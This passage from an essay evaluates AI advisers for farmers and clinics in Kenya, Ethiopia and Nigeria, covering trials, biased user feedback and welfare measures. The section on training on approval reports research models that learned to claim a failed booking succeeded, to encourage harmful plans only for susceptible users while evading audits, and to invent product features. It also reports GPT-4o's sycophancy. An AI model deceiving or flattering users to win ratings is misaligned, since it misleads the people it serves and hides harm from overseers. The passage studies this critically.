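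A more informative part of the survey compared farmers' actions with the advice they had received. Interviewers reminded farmers of their recent questions, without repeating the chatbot's replies, and asked what they had done. The firm's analysts then checked these accounts against the replies.

| Result | Share of the 450 farmers |
|---|---|
| Remembered at least one recent question | 96% |
| Said they had acted on the reply | 66% |
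| Described an action that matched the reply at least partly | 49% |
| Described an action that matched it completely | about 24% |

This is better evidence of changed behavior than asking farmers whether they found the advice useful, although it still relies on their own accounts. It also shows that a farmer can depart from advice and be pleased with the result. One farmer asked how many meals a day a dairy cow needs, and the chatbot recommended two or three balanced ones. He reported increasing the feed from 50 kg to 70 kg a day and said milk production then rose from 18 to 22 liters. The change made him money only if the extra four liters of milk were worth more than the extra 20 kg of feed, which the survey didn't cover.

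Usage records have similar limits. They show what people ask about and whether they return, but a farmer may return because the last answer helped or because she didn't understand it. They also miss people who get the advice secondhand. Seventy-nine percent of the Farmer.Chat users said they had shared its advice in the previous month, so both good and bad recommendations can reach people beyond the app's recorded users.

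### The profit claims for Virtual Agronomist

The claims for Virtual Agronomist, a WhatsApp adviser from the nonprofit iSDA, are much larger. The World Bank reports that yields rose 1.6 times and profits "up to 4.7 times," with more than 60 percent engagement, but it names no study or comparison group. iSDA's *Virtual Agronomist* (2025) reports an average yield gain of about 50 percent in the first season "compared to traditional practices," but doesn't give the number of farmers measured or describe the comparison.

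"Up to" suggests that 4.7 is the best result rather than a typical one. A large multiple can also come from a very small starting profit. In this invented example, two farmers each raise their harvest by a factor of 1.6 and spend $46 more on inputs.

| | Farmer with high costs | Farmer with low costs |
|---|---|---|
| Value of harvest, before and after | $200 → $320 | $200 → $320 |
| Costs, before and after | $180 → $226 | $100 → $146 |
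| Profit, before and after | $20 → $94 | $100 → $174 |
| New profit as a multiple of the old | 4.7 | 1.7 |

Both farmers gain $74, but the first farmer's result would look far better in an advertisement. The multiple would be undefined for a farmer who had previously broken even. The average dollar gain across everyone who received the advice would be much more useful.

"Traditional practices" could mean the same field a year earlier, a neighbor's field, or a separate plot on the same farm. Better rain could explain a gain over the previous year. Farmers who sign up for an adviser may be more skilled than their neighbors, and they may take better care of a plot that someone will measure. For RiceAdvice, the yield gain was 7 percent in the randomized trial and 53 percent in the later comparison with farmers' usual practice, though differences in app version and country may explain part of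 that gap.

Large gains from Virtual Agronomist are still plausible on fields that get little fertilizer. The system also uses current fertilizer prices, a plot's cropping history and estimates of its soil, so it has more of the information needed for profitable advice than a system that considers only yield. But that isn't evidence that its advice raises farmers' profits.

Outside assessments of these tools can also depend on the organizations behind them. In a World Bank report on AI in farming, Krishnakumari (2026) thanks Digital Green's chief executive and Collis of the Gates Foundation, among others, for "extensive inputs." Consulting developers and funders is reasonable because they know the systems well, but it can't replace a comparison that someone else has designed and measured.

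### When the user has to choose what to do

Similar advice can help one person and not another. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues ran an experiment with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, giving a random group of them access to a business assistant built on GPT-4. The assistant had no detectable average effect on revenue or profit. But it lowered performance by nearly 10 percent for owners whose businesses had been doing badly at the start, and may have raised it by over 15 percent for those whose businesses had been doing well.

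The gap appears to have come from which suggestions the owners followed, rather than from differences in their questions or in the assistant's replies. For example, an assistant might tell two shopkeepers to offer a discount and to look for a cheaper supplier. A shopkeeper with healthy margins may gain customers from the discount, while one with thin margins may lose money on every sale. Experts grading the replies would probably give both shopkeepers' advice similar marks, and so miss the harm to the second.

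GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is several generations old, so these percentages may not apply to current assistants. But better answers alone may not close the gap if struggling owners keep choosing suggestions that don't suit them. An assistant might help them more by asking about their costs and then recommending one step.

*Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025) found a similar gap between advice and its use. The study gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Participants got help from one of three language models or from any source they liked, such as a search engine. Given the descriptions directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than those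 who chose their own sources.

On their own, the models were much less accurate about what to do next, choosing the right level of care in 56.3 percent of cases, compared with under 44.2 percent for the people using them. The participants were only imagining their symptoms, and the models were older ones such as GPT-4o. Someone who is really ill may describe their symptoms more fully, but may also be more frightened or in a hurry.

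### Fewer clinical errors, but no clear change in recovery

Giving the advice to a trained clinician avoids some of these problems. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult to check the work of its clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care and have less training than doctors. As an officer fills in a patient's record, GPT-4o reviews it and displays a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but can reject the advice.

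*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits after Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool reviewed the notes from a sample of visits. In the main part of the study, they found that clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it.

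Eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent of the patients whose clinicians had AI Consult said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and about 60 percent of patients had no recorded answer.

The reported reductions imply that the reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI Consult. Yet about 96 percent of the patients who answered were feeling better. Many common illnesses pass on their own, so a clinician can make an error that doesn't delay recovery. Some of these errors, such as prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic or missing high blood pressure, may still matter in ways that a follow-up call after eight days wouldn't reveal.

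Penda also had its own proxy objective, the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. At first, this share was similar for clinicians with and without the tool. Penda then coached the clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues, and the share fell to 20 percent among those with the tool, compared with about 40 percent among those without it. A target like this could encourage clinicians to edit their notes until the alert disappears. But the alerts did track the reviewers' judgments. Reviewers found treatment errors in 68 percent of visits where the treatment alert stayed red and 34 percent of those where it ended green.

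The size of the improvement also depended on who judged it. GPT-4.1 found 22 percent fewer treatment errors when it reviewed the notes, compared with the 13 percent reduction found by physicians. An AI judge may favor notes that another AI has influenced, but the physicians disagreed with one another fairly often, which could have made a real improvement look smaller.

A later randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, used patients' health as its main outcome. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

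The table compares the odds of each result with and without AI Consult. A ratio above 1 means the result was more likely with the tool, and an interval that includes 1 means the trial found no clear difference.

| Result | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rated the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Experts rated the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
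| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 | 0.67 to 1.08 |
| Patient highly satisfied | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |

The experts worked from written notes, so part of the improvement may be in record-keeping rather than care. Patient satisfaction did not indicate whether quality had improved, perhaps because patients never saw the tool.

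Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI Consult group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the result favored AI Consult, with an estimate ranging from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The direction may have changed because some clinics contributed very different numbers of patients to the two groups.

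The trial's designers chose a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures. Under their assumptions, a reduction of a quarter would have had only about a one-in-three chance of reaching statistical significance, so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit. Detecting modest changes in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients.

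Such a trial might miss benefits that appear in individual cases. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. A diagnosis like this could matter more to a family than dozens of better-written notes, but we can't tell from one case how often the tool helps in this way or how often it misleads someone.

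The clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Experts reviewed 1,000 red-alert messages and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20 percent of these cases and ignored it in 23 percent. Unlike the earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. A newer model might write better alerts, but patients would benefit only if clinicians acted on them.

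AI Consult may have had one financial benefit. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient with it, while running the language model cost about $0.04. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and the $0.04 leaves out the other costs of building and maintaining the system.

### The Farmer.Chat trials in Kenya and Ethiopia

Two randomized trials are now testing Farmer.Chat, and both include villages where nobody introduces farmers to it. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) is the registration for the Kenyan trial, which splits 600 villages in Nakuru County evenly among four groups. These receive the chatbot, a short video meant to raise farmers' aspirations, both, or neither. The AEA RCT Registry (2026) lists the Ethiopian trial as *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia*. That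 trial has three groups of villages. In the first, only extension agents learn to use the chatbot. In the second, the agents also introduce it to farmers, and in the third, neither happens.

| | Kenya | Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| Villages | 600 | 317 |
| Primary outcomes | Use of extension services; knowledge and adoption of good practices; agency in decisions | Engagement with the chatbot; knowledge; confidence; adoption of improved practices; productivity |
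| Secondary outcomes | Productivity and production decisions; income and consumption; food security | Food security and consumption; views of the chatbot; anxiety about technology; aspirations |
| Planned end | March 2027 | January 2028 |

Researchers commit in advance to judging a trial by its primary outcomes. The Kenyan trial plans to measure income, consumption and food security, but only as secondary outcomes. The Ethiopian trial's registration mentions income in its summary but doesn't list it as a primary or secondary outcome. Both trials could therefore succeed on several primary outcomes without making farmers better off. Engagement is an especially easy test to pass, because people taught to use an app will almost certainly use it more than people who have never heard of it.

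Adoption isn't a sure sign of benefit either. The Ethiopian researchers plan to measure chemical fertilizer use, but in simulations by Dercon and Christiaensen, fertilizer paid off only in years of near-normal rainfall.

The researchers have practical reasons to emphasize these earlier steps. Income varies so much between farms and seasons that a trial needs a very large sample to measure it precisely. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the Ethiopian trial can reliably detect only a rise in farm revenue of about 21 percent or more. The phone service in Odisha raised the total harvest by 4.1 percent. If Farmer.Chat has a similar effect, the trial will probably find no significant change in revenue, which wouldn't show that the chatbot had failed. Revenue also doesn't account for farmers' costs, so even a clear increase wouldn't show that they made more profit.

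CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centers, reports that a fertilizer advice system raised wheat yields in Ethiopia by 16 to 25 percent in 2025. Farmers received the advice through the chatbot Farmer.Chat, extension services and a second digital platform. Researchers had tested the recommendations in more than 2,700 trials on farms, so they have much stronger support than a chatbot's general knowledge. But the reported gains don't separate the chatbot's contribution from what farmers would have gained by hearing the same advice from an extension agent.

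## How much can feedback from users correct a wrong objective?

A farmer can complain to a chatbot immediately, while the Farmer.Chat trials will take years. If enough users complained, developers might notice a wrong objective and revise it, as the safeguards in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model require. But a farmer must first discover that she is worse off and connect this to the advice. She then needs a way to report it and a reason to be frank. Asking for more ratings would help with only some of these problems.

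### What a user can learn from her own harvest

A farmer who rates fertilizer advice on the day she gets it can judge only whether it sounds sensible. Where there is one rainy season, she sees one result a year. Developers update their models more often than that. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) mentions five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch. The version that gave the advice may therefore have been replaced by the time she harvests her maize.

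A farmer's harvest is also an unreliable guide to whether the advice was good. Suppose the advice lowers her yield by 10 percent, while weather and pests make it vary from season to season with a standard deviation of about 20 percent of its average. If seasons are independent and yields are normally distributed, there is a 36 percent chance that her harvest with the bad advice will be larger than the one before it. Asking more farmers doesn't solve this, because neighbors get the same rain. In a good year, 100,000 users may all be pleased with advice that reduced each of their harvests by a tenth. Changes in crop prices can also hide the effect of bad advice.

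Users also cannot see how they would have done without the advice. McKenzie (2016), in *Can business owners form accurate counterfactuals?*, surveyed participants in a Nigerian business plan competition whose winners received an average of $50,000. Winners estimated how they would have done without the prize, and non-winners estimated how they would have done with it. Winners overestimated how much the prize had helped them stay in business and grow. Non-winners were fairly accurate about how it would have affected their chances of running a firm, but greatly overestimated how much it would have helped the firm grow. The answers also did not show which groups gained most. If people misjudge the effect of $50,000, they will probably find it even harder to judge the effect of a changed fertilizer dose.

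### Detecting a 10 percent loss

A program can detect losses that no single farmer can see, by comparing many farmers who got the advice with many who didn't. When Oyinbo and colleagues planned their trial in northern Nigeria, they used survey data in which maize yields averaged 2,033 kg per hectare, with a standard deviation of 1,676 kg across farmers. Suppose a program there randomly gives advice to one group of farmers and not to another, and wants to be able to detect a 10 percent loss. The number of farmers it needs in each group is

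n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation and δ is the loss, here 203 kg. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent if the advice has no effect. The 0.84 gives the program an 80 percent chance of detecting a real loss of this size, which statisticians call 80 percent power. The result is about 1,070 farmers in each group.

Farmers in one village have similar soil, rain and shops, so eight farmers from the same village provide less information than eight from different places. Oyinbo and colleagues assumed an intracluster correlation of 0.05, meaning that differences between villages account for 5 percent of the variation in yields. If the program assigns whole villages to groups and surveys eight farmers in each village, it needs 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.35 times as many farmers as it would if it assigned farmers individually. Each group then needs about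 1,440 farmers in 180 villages.

| Average loss to detect | Farmers per group, assigned individually | Farmers per group, eight per village |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 170 | 230 |
| 10% | 1,070 | 1,440 |
| 5% | 4,270 | 5,760 |
| 2.5% | 17,070 | 23,040 |

Comparing a farmer's own seasons is easier in one respect, because her land and skill stay roughly the same. But even if her yields vary by only 20 percent of their average, she would need 63 seasons with the advice and 63 without, by the same formula.

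For a large service, these numbers are manageable. Digital Green's chatbot has reached 460,000 people, and two groups of 1,440 would be less than 1 percent of them. But the service would have to measure harvests and include a comparison group. A developer who doesn't want to withhold advice could randomly give farmers one of two reasonable versions of it. This would show which version is better, but not whether either is better than no advice. At the 19 percent response rate of the Farmer.Chat survey, the service would have to contact about 7,600 farmers in each group to get 1,440 responses, and those who answered might still differ from those who didn't.

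Averages are a poor way to find rare but serious harm. If a recommendation halves the harvest of one farmer in 20 and has no effect on the others, the average loss is 2.5 percent, and detecting it requires comparing two groups of about 23,000 farmers each. A few detailed complaints might reveal the problem much sooner, if the affected farmers can still be reached and are willing to talk.

### Whose answers are missing

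People who do badly often stop using a service, which removes them from its surveys. Suppose advice harms 300 of 1,000 farmers in its first season, and then four in five of the harmed farmers leave, compared with one in five of the others. Of the 620 who remain, 60 were harmed, so a survey of them would put the share harmed at about 10 percent instead of 30 percent. The Kenyan loan study by Chen and colleagues missed defaulters in the same way.

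Even people who are easy to find may not reply until someone asks again. In *It takes patience and persistence to get negative feedback about patients' experiences*, Barron, West and colleagues (2014) compared English hospital patients who answered a national survey before a reminder with those who answered after one. The survey had nearly 70,000 respondents, and they concluded that negative feedback takes patience and persistence to collect. A chatbot that asks for a rating only once will tend to miss the people who need a second request.

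Many farmers have no phone to receive a request for feedback. In Krishna's survey of Bihar and Odisha, 39 percent of women had a mobile phone, compared with 86 percent of men. If equal numbers of men and women farm, and phone owners of both sexes reply at the same rate, women will provide 31 percent of the answers. An analyst can give the women's answers more weight, but this assumes that women with phones have had the same experience as the 61 percent without them.

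Shared phones create a different problem, because a service usually identifies a user by a phone number. If a husband reported that new advice raised the harvest, and nobody asked his wife, who did the extra weeding, the service would record the whole household as satisfied.

In-person visits can fill some of these gaps. Krishna found that farmers value AI most when an extension agent or a local woman entrepreneur acts as a go-between. The go-between could ask women without phones how the advice turned out. But farmers may not want to criticize advice to the person who brought it.

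### Praise for the people who run the service

An experiment in Bangalore shows how strongly people's answers can depend on who is asking. Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012) interviewed 450 men, a mix of auto-rickshaw drivers and university students, for *“Yours is Better!” Participant Response Bias in HCI* (human–computer interaction). In the main experiment, the interviewer played the same video clip on two identical phones, said that one used her new video player, and asked for an honest opinion about which looked better. Participants were about 2.5 times as likely to prefer the phone they associated with her as the other one. When a foreign interviewer questioned the drivers through a translator, they were about five times as likely to prefer hers. They preferred it even when the researchers had made its picture obviously worse.

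The students' answers didn't differ significantly between the foreign and the local interviewer, which suggests that social distance made the drivers more deferential. The interviews lasted two or three minutes and the answers had no consequences for the drivers, so a farmer who has lost money might be more candid. Still, many drivers didn't say that the two clips looked the same, even though they risked nothing by saying so.

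The wording of a question can also inflate satisfaction. In *Bias in patient satisfaction surveys*, Dunsch, Evans and colleagues asked more than 2,200 Nigerian patients to agree or disagree with either positive or negative statements about their care, assigned at random. Answers were favorable 95 percent of the time for positive statements and 87 percent for negative ones. According to the World Bank's *Pitfalls of Patient Satisfaction Surveys and How to Avoid Them*, 88 percent agreed that laboratory fees were reasonable, but only 69 percent disagreed that they were too expensive. Some people may agree with whatever an interviewer reads out, so neither figure is necessarily accurate.

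Patients at Nigerian clinics reported high satisfaction even when the clinics had run out of drugs or had no electricity. Satisfaction was slightly higher where staff knew more about diagnosis, so the scores contained some information about the quality of care. In Paraguay, patients' reported satisfaction was 40 percent lower when interviewers asked them at home a few days later than at the clinic. Patients may have been more frank away from the clinic, or they may have had time to find out whether the treatment worked.

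Courtesy doesn't distort every survey. Jiwani, Mutua and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing courtesy reporting bias in facility-based surveys on person-centred maternity care*, compared accounts of childbirth that women in Nairobi and Lusaka gave in a health facility with those that other women gave by phone after going home. On a scale of 0 to 100, average scores were 70.2 in the facility and 69.3 by phone in Nairobi, and 56.8 and 57.5 in Lusaka. Neither difference was statistically significant.

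The phone and in-person scores may have matched because the survey asked 30 questions, many of them about how often particular things had happened, rather than a general question about satisfaction. But the comparison assumes that women speak freely on the phone. Researchers recruited both groups in the facilities, so the scores would also match if both groups were equally polite. Two earlier Kenyan studies found lower scores among women interviewed away from the facility. The phone interviews also had a lower response rate, 81.4 percent in Lusaka compared with 95.5 percent in person.

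Fear, as well as politeness, can keep people quiet. *Psychometric and qualitative assessment of the Client Satisfaction Questionnaire-8*, a study of Syrians using mental health services, notes that patients with few alternatives may avoid criticism for fear of losing access to care. *Measurement, determinants and outcomes of maternal care satisfaction in Nigeria* raises a similar concern about women who expect to need the same staff again. Both papers offer this fear as a possible explanation for high scores, but neither measures how common it is. The Cambodian borrowers who asked CAO to keep their names confidential are a more direct example.

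A user without alternatives may also stay with a service that harms her. A shopkeeper with only one willing lender may take a sixth loan because the fifth left her short of cash, and she would look like a loyal customer in the lender's records. Departures are a useful warning where users can easily switch, but a low departure rate is much less informative in a village with a single adviser.

### Training a system on approval

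People can read users' complaints and weigh them against other evidence. Developers can also train a model directly on users' ratings, so that it learns to produce whatever earns approval. The rating then becomes a proxy objective itself, with all the weaknesses described above.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

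In one task, the model had to book a ticket with a tool that returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and gave poor ratings when told about it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. An AI agricultural adviser could similarly tell a farmer that she had crop insurance after failing to register her. She would be pleased at the time, then find out she was uninsured after her crop failed.

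In another task, simulated users asked a therapy chatbot about harmful plans, such as returning to drugs. Most rewarded sound advice, but a minority rewarded encouragement. Even when this minority was 2 percent of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them from their background and encourage their plans, while giving everyone else sound advice. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have a 13 percent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language barely changed.

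The remedies Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lies with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

The users in the experiment were all simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward bad behavior. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but not how often it does. The researchers also defined susceptible users partly by traits such as gullibility, which low-resource users don't necessarily have. But many low-resource users lack a second source of advice that would expose a false answer, so their ratings may reward false answers for longer.

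A milder version of the problem reached users in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o with several changes, including a new training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became noticeably sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger and impulses. OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and a small trial had suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began withdrawing it within days. The company believes the new reward weakened another one that had been keeping sycophancy in check, though other changes may have contributed. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

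Ratings of Anthropic's Claude suggest that users mark an assistant down for harm they can see. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined over 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions received a higher share of thumbs up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average when users had acted against their own values, often because they already regretted it. A farmer who has just received bad advice usually can't see the harm yet.

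Users rated whole conversations, and we don't know how they would have rated a different reply. Severe problems are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common one, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

Removing approval ratings from training wouldn't necessarily remove sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at successive training stages in three families of open models. Most of it was present before training on people's preferences between answers. That stage increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that dropping a stated answer when a user objects is largely absent from models that have had only the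 initial training on text, and present in every model with further training. The two studies disagree about where this behavior begins, since Yang and colleagues found that models at the initial stage often dropped their answers.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why preference training has mixed effects. It proves that this training increases sycophancy when flattering answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. The same method needn't cause harm if raters can check the facts and mark down false agreement, but a farmer rating advice about an unfamiliar pest usually can't check it.

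### Rating the outcome instead of the conversation

One way to improve ratings is to collect them after users have seen how the advice turned out. An immediate rating depends on what the user expects, and the adviser can raise those expectations without improving the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes simulating the user's decision and its consequences before asking for a rating. The simulation doesn't rely on the adviser's claims, so the adviser can't earn a better rating by making false promises.

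Researchers tested the idea with two versions of a shopping chatbot. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example, and have to ask the chatbot which of three sets had it. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the rater had seen a simulated result of the purchase. A larger language model acted as the rater during training for both. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose over the course of training while the customer's true benefit fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

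Liang and colleagues then had 200 people make imaginary purchases with one of the two versions of the chatbot. Participants rated it before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
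| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The true benefit is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the customer's needs and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1. The two chatbots received almost the same immediate ratings, although one left the average customer worse off than if she had bought nothing.

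User feedback is harder to interpret in farming than in shopping. A shopper can check whether a television has 8K resolution, but a maize harvest depends on the rain as well as the advice. A farmer who rates her fertilizer advice after one harvest would be partly rating the weather. A simulator could show a rater how the same advice would have worked over 20 past seasons, including the droughts, which would remove much of the luck without anyone having to lose a crop.

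The adviser could then learn to exploit mistakes in the simulator. Liang and colleagues argue that the adviser has no incentive to distort a simulation that doesn't depend on its claims, but it can still recommend actions that the simulation overrates. The crop simulator behind Agri-SCHOLAR doesn't penalize ammonia injury to seeds, so a rater who saw only its results would approve a dangerous dose at planting. Developers would still have to check simulated outcomes against real harvests. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect may need more elaborate simulations.

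### What two-way chat could add

Krishna argues that AI, for the first time, closes the feedback loop between farmers and developers in real time. This is a real advance for some kinds of error. A farmer knows immediately that the shop has no potassium, that she can't afford the spray or that the translation makes no sense. She can report these problems without a comparison group, and the chatbot, unlike a recorded message, can suggest something else before planting. If hundreds of farmers report that they can't afford a recommendation, developers also have good evidence that their objective leaves out cost.

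Chat could also help with slower outcomes if the service asks the right questions at the right time. Dell and colleagues cite a study of Indonesian health centers which suggests that asking about events and behavior may be more useful than asking for opinions. People tend to answer "Did you find this helpful?" politely. Politeness is less likely to affect answers to "How many bags did you harvest, and what did you spend on fertilizer?", which also give the service figures it can compare between groups. A lender could ask a week after the due date whether the borrower sold anything or skipped meals to repay.

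These answers would be more informative if someone other than the service's staff collected them and assured users that criticism wouldn't affect their access. The survey should cover a random sample of everyone who ever received advice, including people who have left. Interviewers should try several times to reach each person and visit those without phones. The service also needs to record which version of the advice each person received. With random variation between versions, as in the Nigerian calculation, a few thousand harvest reports could then be enough to detect a loss that wouldn't show up in millions of ratings.

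Developers should keep at least some of these reports out of training. If reported harvests become the reward, an adviser could improve its score by encouraging farmers to exaggerate or by asking leading questions. An independent survey that the model never trains on can reveal this. The survey would still measure only the outcomes its designers thought to include, which is a reason to ask farmers in advance what they value.

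## What should the objective measure, and who should decide?

Designers who ask farmers only about harvests and costs have already decided what counts as doing well. Their survey will favor advice that raises income, even if the family has to work much longer hours or eat less until the harvest. Other measures would favor different advice, but farmers usually have no part in choosing the measure.

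### Five ways to measure welfare

| Measure | What it captures | What it leaves out | What it takes to collect | How a system could raise it without helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net income | Money left after costs | Unpaid work; when the money arrives; who controls it | A record of every sale and cost, including food the family grew and ate | Recommend crops that need more unpaid labor |
| Consumption | What the household eats and uses | Debts, and savings it has used up | Long interviews, ideally several times a year | Encourage borrowing or selling livestock |
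| Food security | Whether people go hungry | Everything beyond having enough food | A few questions, best asked before the harvest | Recommend only staple crops, which may keep families poor |
| Reported wellbeing | How life feels, including stress | Harm that hasn't appeared yet | A few questions, though people interpret the scales differently | Reassure people |
| Informed choices | Whatever the person cares about, including things no survey covers | Effects on the rest of the family; options the person can't afford | A clear explanation of the options, and a record of which ones people saw | Control which options people see |

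Income and consumption are the hardest to measure, and even the large study of the phone service in Odisha couldn't estimate profits precisely. *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2022), a study of cash grants in Kenya, reports that consumption data are costly to gather and that people's claims about their consumption are hard to verify. Verification matters more when the answers have consequences, since a family has a reason to understate its income if it knows that a low income will bring it cheaper credit.

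Even accurate measures can support different decisions, as reported wellbeing and income did in the Nigerian loan trial. The wellbeing results would give a lender reason to approve more applicants with low credit scores, but the income results would not.

Designers can combine several measures into an index, but then they have to decide how much weight to give each one. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) describes two common shortcuts, weighting every component equally and deriving the weights from how the components vary together in the data. Neither shortcut measures how much income a family would give up to have enough food all year.

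### Chilies or maize

In this invented example, an adviser can recommend one of two plans to a family that eats a bag of maize a month. Under the first, the family grows chilies and earns $330 after costs. Under the second, it spends $30 on inputs and grows 12 bags of maize, plus beans that it sells for $90. Maize is worth $20 a bag at harvest but costs $30 a bag by the time the chilies are ready to sell.

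| | Chilies | Maize and beans |
|---|---|---|
| Net income, with maize at its harvest price | $330 | $300 |
| Maize the family can eat | 11 bags | 12 bags |
| Cash left after buying food | $0 | $60 |

An adviser that maximizes net income recommends chilies, and one that maximizes food security recommends maize and beans. Valuing the maize at $30 a bag, the price the family would have to pay for it, raises the income from maize and beans to $420, and both advisers then recommend that plan.

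But that correction would be wrong for some families. A family with enough stored maize to last until the next harvest could grow chilies, buy 12 bags at $20 each and have $90 left, so chilies would be better for it on both measures. The adviser could find this out with one question about how much maize the family has stored.

### Asking farmers what they would give up

Researchers can learn something about people's priorities before a system exists by running a choice experiment. They ask people to choose between hypothetical options that differ in several ways at once. Researchers can then estimate how much of one thing people would give up for another, without asking them to report back after every harvest.

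*Farmers' preferences for high-input agriculture supported by site-specific extension services* (Oyinbo, Chamberlin and colleagues, 2019) reports such an experiment, run in northern Nigeria during the development of Nutrient Expert, a fertilizer tool the team later tested in a randomized trial. *Maize Farmers' Preferences for ICT-based extension services*, an earlier conference paper by Oyinbo, Maertens and colleagues, gives the details. Each of the 774 farmers looked at six cards, each offering two fertilizer plans and the option of keeping to current practice. The plans differed in the dose, how to apply it, the type of seed, the cost, the expected yield, and how many years in five the yield would fall below a tonne per hectare. The cards used pictures because many farmers could not read well.

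A statistical model sorted the farmers into two groups. The larger group, 63 percent of farmers, preferred higher doses and improved seed. The other 37 percent preferred lower doses, lower costs and steadier harvests. They were poorer, and 9 percent of them had access to credit, compared with 27 percent of the larger group. A single objective fitted to the average farmer would have suited neither group well.

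On the scales used on the cards, farmers in the poorer group would give up about 2.2 tonnes per hectare of expected yield to have one fewer bad year in five. An objective can't use this figure directly as an exchange rate, because maize yields in the area average only about two tonnes per hectare, but it does suggest that bad years matter a great deal to these farmers. The estimate for the better-off group is 1.2 tonnes, which is too imprecise to show whether they would give up any yield at all.

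The better-off farmers also preferred plans that cost more, even when the plans were otherwise identical. Oyinbo and colleagues suggest that these farmers took a high price as a sign of quality, or that some ignored the cost. But the preference also appeared among farmers who said they had considered every feature, so inattention can't fully explain it. An adviser that learned its objective from these choices would recommend more expensive inputs even when they added nothing to the harvest.

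Oyinbo and colleagues conclude that advisory tools should tell farmers how risky the results are and let them switch between low-risk and high-risk recommendations. Tool designers would use the experiment to decide which options to offer, and each farmer would make the final choice.

### Lives and income in Ghana and Kenya

Some trade-offs are too large for a single user to settle. An organization that funds both health calls and farm advice has to decide how much extra income is worth as much as preventing a child's death. GiveWell, an American nonprofit that recommends grants, directed $397 million to health and development programs in 2024, according to IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*. GiveWell compares such outcomes using explicit "moral weights," which originally relied heavily on the views of its own staff.

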